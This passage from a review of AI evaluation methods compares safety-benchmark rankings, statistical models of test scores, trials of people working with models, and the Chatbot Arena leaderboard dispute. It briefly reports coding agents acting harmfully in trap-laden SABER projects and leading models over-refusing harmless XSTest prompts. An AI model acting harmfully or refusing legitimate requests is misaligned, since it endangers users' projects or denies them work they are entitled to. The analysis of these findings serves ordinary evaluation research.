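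Some of this agreement could arise because models from the same family tend to behave alike, and three of these models are from DeepSeek, three from Qwen and two from GLM. The next table therefore includes only one model from each family. A rank of 1 is the safest, and tied models share the average of their ranks.

| Model | HarmBench | AgentHarm | PrivacyLens | SafeToolBench | InjecAgent | AgentDyn | NAAMSE | Skill-Inject |
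|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 6.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1 | 3.5 | 2 | 4 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 4 | 4 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 2 | 3.5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 7 | 2 | 2 |
| GLM-5 | 5 | 7 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 4 | 2 | 6 | 6.5 | 6 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 8 | 8 | 7 | 3 | 7 | 8 | 7 | 6 |
| Ling-flash-2.0 | 7 | 5 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 3 | 8 | 8 |

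W is still 0.49. Claude and GPT are usually near the top, and DeepSeek and Ling near the bottom. The four families in the middle change places from test to test, so a single benchmark is poor evidence about which of them is safer. The top and bottom families sometimes move too. On SafeToolBench, which scores the risk of planned tool use, Claude ties with Qwen in the lower half and DeepSeek ranks third.

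Tests can rank models similarly but find very different rates of harmful behavior, so a model that ranks well can still be unsafe. SABER, the new benchmark, places coding agents in realistic project folders that contain traps, such as a malicious build file or a warning in the documentation. Its ranking of the 13 models correlates at about 0.63 with their average rank on the eight older tests. But Claude Opus 4.6, which scored close to zero on most of the older tests, did something harmful in 54.7% of the SABER runs that counted.

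A model's score can differ even when two teams use the same benchmark. On AgentHarm, Hu and colleagues report that Qwen 3.5 35B complied with none of the harmful requests, while Li and colleagues recorded 16% of its results as unsafe. The teams used different samples and measures, so both figures could be correct.

The choice of harness affected SABER's ranking less than the choice of test did. Rankings from three harnesses on the same 100 tasks had correlations of 0.83 to 0.89.

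The eight tests might also agree because they all reward refusal. The ninth test, XSTest, measures whether models answer harmless requests that sound dangerous. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 had the lowest scores, 32.2% and 53.6%, and Hu and colleagues conclude that part of these models' safety comes from refusing too much. Across the 13 models, those that rank higher on the other eight tests tend to rank lower on XSTest, with a correlation of about −0.55 between XSTest rank and average rank on the other eight.

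That conclusion depends on how the team scored XSTest, which contains 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones. If the percentages cover all 450 prompts, a model that answered every safe prompt and refused every unsafe one would score 56%, and GPT-5.4 would be close to ideal. Models that also answered unsafe prompts would score higher, which could produce the negative correlation even if no model refused safe prompts.

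### Safety scores and general capability

In 2024, Ren and colleagues argued in *Safetywashing* that scores on many safety benchmarks rose with general capability, so a developer could present an ordinary gain in capability as progress on safety. Their evidence came from models long since replaced, and from tests in which models mostly answered questions.

Newer results with agents don't show a consistent relationship. Within the Qwen3.5 family, the largest model complied with more of HarmBench's harmful requests than the middle one (8.1% against 3.1%), but the largest did slightly better on SABER, with a harm rate of 73.4% against 77.3%. DeepSeek-V3.2 had a higher SABER harm rate than the older V3, 79.6% against 72.4%. Hu and colleagues suggest that an agent that gets further with its tasks has more chances to do damage. SABER's harm rates exclude runs in which the agent achieved nothing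 useful, which made up 26.1% of V3's runs and 13.8% of V3.2's. Counting all runs widens the gap, to about 69% for V3.2 and 54% for V3.

Li and colleagues found similar reports in the papers they reviewed, but did not verify them. Several of these papers describe more capable agents as easier to attack or more likely to misbehave on their own. Li and colleagues also cite a web-browsing benchmark whose creators coined the phrase "security by incompetence" for attacks that fail only because the agent can't carry them out.

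More capable models can therefore look either safer or less safe, depending on the test. In WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to biological weapons, a correct answer counts as unsafe, so better-informed models score worse by design. Li and colleagues recommend comparing the safety of agents that are equally good at ordinary tasks. This would help show whether an agent avoids harm because it is cautious or because it is incompetent, but the 24 benchmarks that measure only safety lack the data for such a comparison.

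### Factor analysis

Rank correlations show that tests agree but not why. Factor analysis tries to explain the correlations with a few hidden qualities called factors. In the simplest version, with one factor and standardised scores,

*x*<sub>i</sub> = λ<sub>i</sub>*f* + *e*<sub>i</sub>

*x*<sub>i</sub> is a model's score on test *i*, *f* is its level of the hidden quality, or factor, and *e*<sub>i</sub> is whatever affects that test alone. The loading λ<sub>i</sub> measures how strongly the test depends on the factor. The correlation between two tests should be the product of their loadings. If three tests have loadings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, the first two should correlate at 0.72, and the third should correlate at 0.27 with the first and 0.24 with the second. When the real correlations don't fit this pattern, researchers add factors.

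Factor analysis can find a common factor behind scores on different tests, but it doesn't show what that factor represents. Kearns analysed 4,395 open models on 19 groups of reasoning questions from the benchmark BIG-Bench Hard. The rank correlation between groups averaged 0.64. It was 0.93 for two groups that both involve looking things up in lists, and 0.11 for sports knowledge and a puzzle about liars. A standard factor model found one dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the variation that the groups shared. Earlier researchers had called such a factor "artificial general ability", but models with more parameters tend to score higher on it, which supports Kearns's view that such factors often reflect model size.

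Kearns's alternative includes size explicitly and assumes that scores follow an S-shaped curve as ability grows. It produces three sizeable factors, with shares of 41%, 36% and 14%, instead of one dominant one. Kearns credits the inclusion of size with showing that the dominant factor was an illusion. However, a version with the S-shaped curve but no information about size gives nearly the same split (41%, 37% and 14%), so the curve seems to have made the difference.

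The new model also had a lower average error when predicting scores on groups of questions not used to fit it, 1.16 against 1.47 for an earlier method. The difference was not statistically significant, and about 70% of the total improvement came from one of the 19 groups. Kearns included no safety benchmarks, so the analysis can't show whether safety scores share a factor of their own.

### Item response theory

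Item response theory, which test designers developed for school and university exams, looks at single questions instead of total scores. The version most relevant here gives each question two properties:

P(safe answer) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−*a*(θ − *b*)</sup>)

θ is the model's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty, and *a* is its discrimination, which says how sharply it separates stronger models from weaker ones. Take a question with *b* = 1 and *a* = 2. A model with θ = 1 answers safely half the time, one with θ = 2 does so 88% of the time, and one with θ = 0 only 12%. With *a* = 0.5, the last two figures would be 62% and 38%, so the answer would reveal much less about the model.

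Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, fitted this formula separately to six safety benchmarks, with 29 to 82 models each. Choosing the most informative questions for each model saves a lot of testing. On AIR-Bench 2024, six questions out of 5,694 were enough to rank ten new models with a correlation of 0.91 to the full benchmark, compared with 0.73 for six random questions. But on SafetyBench, a large multiple-choice test, random selection reached a correlation of 0.90 with fewer questions than any other method.

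Six questions may not be enough to separate two leading models, even with a correlation of 0.91 across models that range from weak to strong. That correlation is with the same benchmark's full score, so the short version will also reproduce any bias in the full one.

Spagliardi and colleagues also report that ability estimates can separate models near the maximum score. On Anthropic's red-teaming prompts, 67 of 77 models scored above 95%, and their ability estimates ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. But the formula for ability mostly spreads out the highest scores. On 1,000 questions, a model that scores 95.7% fails 43 and a model that scores 99.9% fails one, so the raw scores are already easy to tell apart. Ability estimates and raw scores also rank the models almost identically.

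The highest ability estimates are also the least certain. A question provides *a*²P(1 − P) of information, where P is the probability that the model answers it safely. With *a* = 1, a question the model answers safely half the time provides 0.25, and one it answers safely 99.9% of the time provides 0.001. It therefore takes about 250 questions of the second kind to provide as much information as one of the first.

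The basic formula gives each model a single ability. Spagliardi and colleagues warn that safety may not be a single trait, because a model can resist harmful requests and still be vulnerable to prompt injection. For the same reason, they didn't try to validate one safety benchmark against another.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI uses a related formula to put general capability on one scale. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, its index combines 41 benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula for a model's expected score on a benchmark:

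expected score = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−α(*C* − *D*)</sup>)

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. ARC-AGI, a test of abstract reasoning, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine learning tasks, both have a difficulty of 145.4 but different slopes. Raising a model's score from 20% to 80% takes about 13 points of capability on ARC-AGI and about 35 on WeirdML.

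Scores from models tested on several benchmarks make it possible to place those benchmarks on one scale. Suppose two benchmarks each have a slope of 0.1, and model A scores 50% on the old one and 20% on the new one. The formula then rates the new benchmark as 13.9 points harder. If model B scores 50% on the new benchmark, its capability is 13.9 points above A's, even though B was never tested on the old one. Epoch AI fits all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes at once, and sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. It includes only models with at least four scores between 10% and 90%.

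The chain of comparisons works only if the benchmarks all measure the same ability and differ only in difficulty and slope. If B comes from a family that is unusually good at programming and the new benchmark tests programming, B's index will overstate its ability at everything else. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* objects to the single scale because some benchmarks are trivial for people but hard for models, and it uses four abilities instead. It also cites an Epoch AI analysis, *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, as evidence that a single dimension can't fully describe how models differ. Epoch AI also publishes separate indexes for software engineering and mathematics.

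The size of a gap between scores is harder to interpret than its direction. *The Epoch Brief* of November 2026 gives Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 174, 24 points above GPT-5. That gap is larger than the 20 points between GPT-5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but it may not be a larger practical improvement. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* argues that benchmarks can show which model is better but not by how much, because a small difference in score could reflect a large difference in real ability, or the reverse. The distances the formula produces depend on its assumption about the shape of the curve.

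The scores used in the index also have the usual problems with harnesses and settings. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a summary of the research behind the index, calls the work "just an early attempt" and lists like-for-like scores among the things still needed. Google DeepMind, whose models the index ranks, funded that research and helped carry it out, though Epoch AI describes the index as its own independent product. The index is still better than any one benchmark for a rough comparison of families across many tasks, because a flaw in one test affects the result less.

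### Perplexity as a common yardstick

In November 2026, OpenAI's leaders proposed a measure that needs no questions or answer key. As The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want AI developers to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and to pass each limit only after showing adequate safeguards. The yardstick, suggested by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. For a text of *N* tokens,

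perplexity = 2<sup>*H*</sup>, where *H* = −(1/*N*) Σ log₂ *p*<sub>i</sub>

and *p*<sub>i</sub> is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If a model gives four successive tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, *H* is 1.5 bits and the perplexity is about 2.8. The model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between 2.8 equally likely tokens. Lower is better.

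Perplexity avoids many of the faults that affect benchmarks because measuring it doesn't require extracting an answer, relying on a judge that could be swayed or choosing an agent harness. It also changes smoothly, so it can show progress after an exam-style test has saturated. OpenAI had published its own record a week earlier, in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, using its internal code as the text to predict.

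Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, sharing Anthropic's own figures and offering to collaborate. But Kaplan argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. Kaplan also warned that limits on perplexity would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful results. This training can make a model much better at long tasks without making it better at predicting text, so a developer could stay within a perplexity limit while its agents kept improving.

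Model families are also hard to compare on perplexity, which is measured per token, because each family splits text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a 1,000-character text equally well, at 400 bits in total. If one splits it into 200 tokens and the other into 250, their perplexities are 4.0 and 3.0. Dividing the bits by characters instead gives both models 0.4 bits per character.

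The choice of text is harder to settle. A public text may be in some models' training data. A company's private code is unlikely to be in its rivals' training data, but the rivals can't run the test themselves, and the company's own models may have learned the code's style. An outside body could hold a varied set of unpublished texts and test every developer's models on them. That would make the numbers comparable, but it wouldn't answer Kaplan's objection that they leave out much of what the models can do.

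## Trials with people: whether scores carry over to use

Even if every benchmark ranked the models the same way, people might not do better work with the top one. Finding out requires giving people the models and measuring what they achieve. The most informative trials compare the model alone, people alone, and people using the model on the same tasks. By one count, only 30% of agent evaluations include a human-centred metric. These trials also test whether that matters, since leaving such metrics out would do little harm if a model's score alone predicted what people achieve with it.

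### Test questions turned into conversations

*ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) made this three-way comparison with 396 questions from MMLU, the multiple-choice exam benchmark. The questions covered mathematics at three levels, physics and moral judgement, and the researchers first removed those they found faulty. In the main study, 650 paid participants each answered a few questions alone and nine more with a chatbot, either GPT-4o or the much smaller Llama-3.1-8b. They earned 10 cents for each correct answer and could talk to the chatbot however they liked.

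Testers usually make a model answer MMLU questions with a single letter. These scores differed by an average of 21 percentage points from the accuracy of people using the same model. Letting the model answer in its own words reduced the difference to 10 points, so about half of the gap came from the test's format.

Answer format also affects scores in medicine. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026), six newer models judged how urgently patients needed care, based on the same cases written in everyday language. They were right 84.4% of the time when they had to reply with one letter and 78.7% when they replied freely.

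The other half of the gap in *ChatBench* still affects comparisons between models. When the models answered freely on their own, GPT-4o beat Llama by 25 points on average. Its lead was only 9 points among people who went straight to the chatbot, and 5 points among people who first tried each question themselves. Someone choosing between a large model and a cheap one could reasonably decide differently based on the smaller figures.

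The conversations help to explain the difference. Only 34% resembled the benchmark, with the participant copying the question almost word for word and submitting the model's answer. Chang and colleagues also found more than 300 conversations in which the participant got a question wrong even though GPT-4o had answered it correctly in all 50 solo attempts. In 64% of these, GPT-4o never gave the right answer, often because the participant had asked a slightly different question or left out a number. In the other 36%, it gave the right answer but the participant chose another one.

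Researchers could therefore have predicted most of these failures from a record of how people phrase their requests, and many of the rest from a record of whether people accept good advice. The percentages are approximate because GPT-4o itself sorted the conversations into these categories.

### Medical advice

A University of Oxford team led by Andrew Bean, who also led the review of 445 benchmarks, ran the best-known trial of this kind and published it as a preprint in 2025. The team gave 1,298 members of the public ten medical scenarios and asked what might be wrong and what kind of care to seek. Participants used GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or, in the control group, any source they liked. On their own, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3%. People using the models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose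 the right level of care in less than 44.2%, no better than the control group. They often left out symptoms and often ignored correct suggestions.

Even doctors, who can describe a case properly, don't always benefit from using a model. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarises a 2024 trial in which doctors with GPT-4 had a median diagnostic reasoning score of 76%, compared with 74% for doctors without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The doctors therefore had access to better answers than their own but gained almost nothing. The most relevant measure is probably how often they changed their minds when the model was right, though they may also have asked it narrower questions than the researchers did.

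Other clinicians have gained more. *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"* (2026) reanalyses two studies with 8,723 judgements, each by one clinician on one case. In all six clinical settings, clinicians did better with AI than without it, but worse than the AI alone. In the melanoma setting, they scored 8.4 points higher with AI support, but still 2.1 points below the AI alone, a gap that could be due to chance. When the AI also explained its predictions, they were 3.3 points below it.

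### Programmers who thought they were faster

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do. METR paid 16 professional programmers $150 an hour to complete 246 tasks, such as fixing bugs and adding features, on projects they had worked on for five years on average. The programmers listed their tasks in advance, and a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI for each one. When they could, most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

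The team measured the change in completion time:

S = (average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1

Adjusted for task difficulty, S was 0.19, so work that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took 119 with it. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed it had cut their time by 20%. Economics experts had predicted a cut of 39%, and machine learning experts had predicted 38%.

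The trial doesn't include a benchmark score for the same tasks, so it tests expectations about AI more directly than it tests any benchmark. But it suggests why high coding scores may not carry over to use. Becker and colleagues mention early evidence that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, working alone, could often write the main part of a change but left out tests or documentation, or broke the project's style rules. Such work could pass a benchmark that only runs a test suite, but the projects' maintainers would not accept it.

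Measuring how long developers spent checking the AI's output would have given a useful warning of the slowdown. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to its code. Screen recordings showed that they spent 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output when AI was allowed. For a 119-minute task, that is about 11 minutes, which equals more than half of the extra time. But they also spent less time writing code, so those 11 minutes can't simply be counted as part of the slowdown.

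A satisfaction survey would probably have been misleading, since the developers thought they were faster and many kept using Cursor. Beliefs about speed are useful only alongside a measurement of it. The developers did have some skill at estimating. Their forecasts of how long each task would take had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, whether or not they could use AI.

Becker and colleagues warn against applying the result to all programming. Developers who know a large project very well have less to gain from help, and the slowdown was greater on the tasks they knew best.

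### The follow-up, and why it broke down

Starting in August 2025, METR (2026) repeated the experiment with newer tools, ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. The developers contributed more than 800 tasks in total.

| Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| The original 16, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Ten of them, in the follow-up | −18% | −38% to +9% |
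| 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both later estimates point to a speed-up, but both intervals include zero. METR considers the estimates unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, perhaps partly because the pay had fallen to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it.

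The trial therefore missed the tasks on which AI would have helped most, so the true speed-up is probably larger. It is hard to know how much larger, because most of the other evidence is developers' own estimates. People surveyed by METR (2026) typically said that AI had doubled the value of their work by March 2026. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, possibly because they knew about the earlier trial.

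### A trial with an agent

*Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) combined a benchmark with a small trial. The benchmark, CORE-Bench, tests whether an agent can run a published study's code and get the same results. On a corrected version with 39 tasks, GPT-5.4 scored 97.4% at its highest reasoning setting, working in OpenAI's Codex tool. The team then tested whether the same agent would save people time on papers outside the benchmark.

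In a study they co-wrote, five researchers tried to reproduce results from 20 papers in machine learning and social science. Each attempted five papers with the agent and five without any generative AI, in random order, for a total of 50 sessions. Sessions without the agent took 2.11 times as long as those with it. The real difference may be larger, because five of the 25 sessions without the agent hit the three-hour limit and none with it did.

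In this case, the high benchmark score carried over to use. The agent did all the work itself in 19 of its 25 sessions, apart from two set-up steps. In the other six, a person stepped in, with help ranging from a small suggestion to correcting a major error. How often a person had to step in would be the most useful human-centred measure here. The team measured the length of the whole session, so the person's own working time could have fallen even more.

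The evidence on quality is much weaker. Nadgir and colleagues had no verified answers apart from the results printed in the papers, so they can't say whether the faster reproductions were more often correct. The participants also co-wrote the study and knew when they were using the agent.

Someone who uses the agent still has to decide which results to check, and the agent's reported confidence doesn't help. In a separate test of five models in Codex, the agents' confidence was no better than guessing at telling correct answers from wrong ones. The agents solved 93% of tasks but reported an average confidence of only 32.1%.

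### When people add something

A benchmark of the model alone can also understate what people will achieve with it. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to language models raised beginners' accuracy on computer-based biology tasks from about 5% to over 17%. The paper describes this as 4.16 times the accuracy, but that figure is an odds ratio, and accuracy itself was about 3.5 times as high. On a virology test, beginners with models scored 0.277 and those with only the internet scored 0.051. On one long-form virology test, the models made no clear difference.

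The assisted beginners often came close to the models' own scores and sometimes beat them, so a developer that tests only the model can't assume its score is the most a beginner could achieve with it. This matters for safety testing because the tasks involve knowledge that could help someone cause harm.

*ChatBench* has similar cases. When participants answered a question alone and then again with the chatbot, 54% of their wrong answers became right and 10% of their right answers became wrong. People using Llama did better than Llama alone on 44% of the questions and worse on 39%. Some of these differences are due to chance, since a question needed only five answers from assisted participants to be included. But participants caught some of Llama's mistakes, and their questions sometimes led it to an answer it had almost never found alone.

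The largest collection of results is *AutoAnalysis* (2026), a meta-analysis that software keeps up to date. The results vary, but on average across 1,955 comparisons, people with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI would beat about 70% of people without it.

Only 171 of the comparisons also tested the AI alone. In those, people working with the AI did on average 0.35 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. This comparison is slightly biased against the combination, because choosing the better performer after seeing the results favors whichever side had better luck. The results also varied widely between studies, so the average is a poor predictor of the result for any one job.

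An earlier meta-analysis by the same team, summarised in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, found that when people were better than the AI at a task, people working with the AI outperformed either alone by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, the combination did 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI alone. The coding benchmark cited in *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"* fits this pattern, with the agent alone passing 0.67% of the tasks, people alone 18.89%, and people with the agent 31.11%. A model's score is therefore more useful alongside a score for the people who will use it.

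### Whether simulated users can replace people

Trials would be much easier if a language model could play the person. Zhou and colleagues made the clearest comparison by replacing the simulated customers in τ-bench with 451 people. The agent, GPT-5.2, succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8% with the most favourable one.

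Simulated customers make the agent's job easier partly because they are more polite than people and send fewer short messages. As the customer, GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its messages, compared with 15.3% for people. People sent short messages 29.0% of the time, compared with 1.0% for GPT-4o, so the agent had to ask them for more information.

On success rates alone, though, the best simulators are fairly close to people. With tasks grouped by difficulty, the agent's success rate with GPT-4o as the customer differed from its rate with people by 9.6 points on average. Its rates with separate groups of people differed by 8.1 points. Other simulators gave results further from those with people.

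*Lost in Simulation*, by Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, found larger errors on individual tasks. The study used 18 τ-bench shopping tasks, three at each of six levels of difficulty, based on how often a GPT-4o agent had succeeded in five tries with a simulated customer. The agent succeeded with 30.8% of US participants on the tasks it had failed every time in simulation, and with only 39.0% on those where it had succeeded three times out of five.

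Part of this pattern comes from how the researchers chose the tasks. An agent that succeeds at a task 30% of the time has about a 17% chance of failing five times in a row, so some of the "impossible" tasks were probably ones the agent could sometimes complete. Averaged over all six levels, the simulated success rate was 50%, close to the 45.2% for US participants.

But a single simulated customer gives one score for all users, and even if that average is accurate, it can hide differences between groups. The agent succeeded with 50.6% of speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% of speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among people aged 55 and over, the figures were 52.1% and 33.4%, though the second figure comes from only 22 people.

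Training a simulator on real conversations can help. Chang and colleagues tested how well different methods predicted people's accuracy with each chatbot on questions the simulator had not seen in training. The table shows the correlations.

| Method | People using GPT-4o | People using Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone, one-letter answers | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| Model alone, free answers | 0.49 | 0.61 |
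| Simulated user, no extra training | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| Simulated user trained on the study's conversations | 0.63 | 0.65 |

Without training, the simulated user predicted real users' scores less accurately than a test with no user, in which the model answered freely. It rarely made the mistakes people make, so it predicted too many perfect scores. Training fixed much of this, but it required thousands of conversations with real people, and for Llama the trained simulator was only slightly better than the test with no user.

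Instructions alone may not be enough to make a model behave like a real customer. When Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5 mini to behave more like the customers in their study, some of its habits became more realistic, but its overall score for similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

The grader's results can also differ from users' judgments, whoever plays the customer. People considered the task a success in 70.6% of the conversations that τ-bench marked as failures, and a failure or only a partial success in 33% of those it marked as successes. Neither is always right, because customers can't see whether the agent changed the database correctly, and τ-bench doesn't measure whether they would come back.

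Simulators are still useful for trying out many agents cheaply. *RealCLI*, which uses a simulated user, found that agents with similar task success could differ in how well they collaborated. Zhou and colleagues suggest testing widely with simulators, then having people do a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to check whether the agents rank in the same order. That seems sensible, but they studied only customer service, and a simulator that works there may not work for programming or medical advice.

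### Cost and delay

A trial's cost depends mostly on whose time it uses. Base pay for the 650 participants in the main *ChatBench* study came to $3,250. The first METR trial took about 490 hours of developers' time, or roughly $74,000 at $150 an hour, not counting the work of the researchers who labelled 143 hours of screen recordings. Large AI companies can afford either trial, but many university groups would struggle to pay for the second.

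Delay is harder to avoid. In August 2024, Alibaba randomly assigned 647 customer service workers to work with or without an AI agent and collected 680,676 chats in 17 days. The paper on the trial, *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, came out in May 2026, 20 months after Alibaba had given the agent to all its workers. Developers can also retire a model before a study begins. *Lost in Simulation* considered Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which the τ-bench paper had tested, but Anthropic had retired it.

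A trial's numbers can therefore be out of date by the time they are published, and the METR results suggest that an effect may change direction within a year. METR is considering other designs. Giving every developer the same fixed tasks would stop them from leaving out tasks they want to use AI for, but they would no longer be doing their own work. Assigning each developer to use AI for all tasks or none would also prevent this, but even fewer people might agree to take part, and the trial would need more of them to detect the same effect.

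## Leaderboard records and interviews: how scores are chosen and used

Trials with people take months, so most buyers rely on published scores, and developers have a lot of influence over which scores are published. Leaderboard records and release announcements show what developers chose to publish, and interviews help explain how people use the scores.

### The Chatbot Arena dispute

Chatbot Arena, which its operators now call Arena, is a website where anyone can type a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. It opened in 2023 and soon became the best-known ranking of chatbots. Its scores come from the Bradley–Terry model, a formula also common in sports rankings. It gives each competitor a strength π and assumes that

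P(*i* beats *j*) = π<sub>i</sub> / (π<sub>i</sub> + π<sub>j</sub>)

The site converts these strengths to points. A model that leads another by 100 points should win about 64% of the votes between them, and one that leads by 17 points about 52%.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed records of about 2 million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 developers. Most of the team worked for Cohere, whose models compete on the site. They began investigating after one of Cohere's models seemed to appear less often than its rivals.

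They found that developers could test unreleased models under made-up names, see the scores and publish only the score they liked best. Between January and March 2025, Meta tested 27 such models before releasing Llama 4, and Google tested ten. The team found none from academic labs. Private testing was common by the operators' own count. LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* lists more than 300 pre-release tests alongside more than 400 public models.

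LMArena's operators replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that their policy had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could run private tests. They argued that large companies ran more of them because they build more models. They also counted nine private tests by Cohere itself in 2025, including tests of image models. Singh and colleagues counted four on the main site and say they submitted these for their own experiments.

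### Why the best of several scores is too high

Suppose a developer submits *N* identical copies of a model whose true score is 1,200. Each measured score is off by a random amount with standard deviation σ. The highest of them will on average be

1,200 + *c*<sub>N</sub>σ

where *c*<sub>N</sub> is the average maximum of *N* random draws from a standard bell curve. For evenly matched models, σ is roughly 350 points divided by the square root of the number of votes, which gives 11 points after 1,000 votes and 6 after 3,000.

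| Copies tested | *c*<sub>N</sub> | Inflation with 1,000 votes each | Inflation with 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 | 4 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 | 10 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 | 13 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 25 | 14 |

Singh and colleagues tried this with two identical copies of a Cohere model. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. LMArena objected that the gap is ordinary noise because the two margins of error overlap. That is correct, but a developer who can publish only the higher score still benefits from the noise.

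In practice, the variants differ. Two versions of another Cohere model, both strong candidates in the company's internal tests, scored 1,059 and 1,097. Suppose the variants' true scores and the measurement error each have a standard deviation of 10 points. The best of ten variants would then score about 22 points above the average, and about half of that lead would be real. LMArena emphasizes the real gain, arguing that a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. Singh and colleagues worry that the winning variant may only suit the tastes of the site's voters.

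The two sides also disagree about the size of the effect. The summary of findings in *The Leaderboard Illusion* gives a gain of about 100 points from testing ten variants, while the main text gives about 50 points from testing 20. These can't both come from the same bell curve, because a spread that yields 50 points with 20 variants yields only about 41 with ten. LMArena points out that the spread in this simulation was an arbitrary choice. It estimates a gain of 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, close to the 14 in the table. Luck alone therefore probably adds 10 to 25 points for a developer who tests many variants, which is much less than 100 but enough to pass several rivals.

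LMArena adds that the inflation disappears as new votes arrive. If the old votes still count, it shrinks gradually. A model with 3,000 votes and 11 points of inflation would still be inflated by about 5.5 points after 3,000 more votes.

### Unequal access to votes and prompts

Developers also get data from the site, because they can collect the prompts that users send to their models. Singh and colleagues estimate that closed models received 61.4% of this data, including 20.4% for OpenAI's and 19.2% for Google's. Models with downloadable weights received 29.7%, and fully open-source models received 8.9%. LMArena objected that the study put open models at 8.8%, and said the true figure was 40.9%. But the study's two open categories add up to 38.6%, so the disagreement is mostly about which models count as open.

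Old prompts can help a developer prepare for new ones. Of the prompts that Cohere's models received in December 2024, 7.3% were repeated word for word in January. To test how much such data might help, the team trained three versions of a small model with different shares of Arena data. The version trained without Arena data beat Llama 3.1 8B on 23.5% of the questions in ArenaHard, a set of 500 prompts from the site, while the version trained with 70% Arena data won on 49.9%. The second version scored slightly lower on the exam questions in MMLU, at 65.9% compared with 66.5%, so the improvement didn't carry over to general knowledge.

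LMArena fairly objects that a language model, rather than human voters, judged those 500 answers. ArenaHard ranks existing models much as voters do, but training a model on Arena data might raise its scores from the judge more than its scores from people. The experiment makes it plausible that such training gives a model an advantage, but it doesn't measure that advantage on the real leaderboard.

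### What Arena has changed

Singh and colleagues made five recommendations. The table compares them with the site's policy of 30 April 2026.

| What Singh and colleagues recommended | What Arena now does |
|---|---|
| Publish every private score | Shares private results only with the developer |
| Limit the number of private variants per developer | Allows several, as far as the system can cope |
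| Retire open and closed models at equal rates | Has no such rule |
| Choose contests to reduce uncertainty about scores | Gives public models roughly equal chances, with extra contests for new and leading ones |
| List all retired models | Keeps a public list |

The site has therefore become more open about its practices, but developers can still pick the best of several private scores. The main safeguard is a "preliminary" tag. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, since September 2025 a model that its developer first tested anonymously has carried this tag until it has enough new votes. LMArena originally proposed requiring 2,000 new votes, and only for developers who tested more than ten models at once. The current rule covers every model first tested anonymously by its developer but doesn't specify how many votes are needed.

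Another change addresses a separate problem with Llama 4. The leaderboard's operators said Meta should have made clear that its entry was a version customised for human preference (as quoted in Willison, 2025). A developer who wants a score listed before a model's general release must now confirm in writing that the tested and released versions are identical.

The operators have also found a bias in contests where the two models join a conversation that the user started with another model. Models from the same developer as that earlier model had an advantage, and the scoring formula has corrected for it since May 2026.

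### Which benchmarks developers announce

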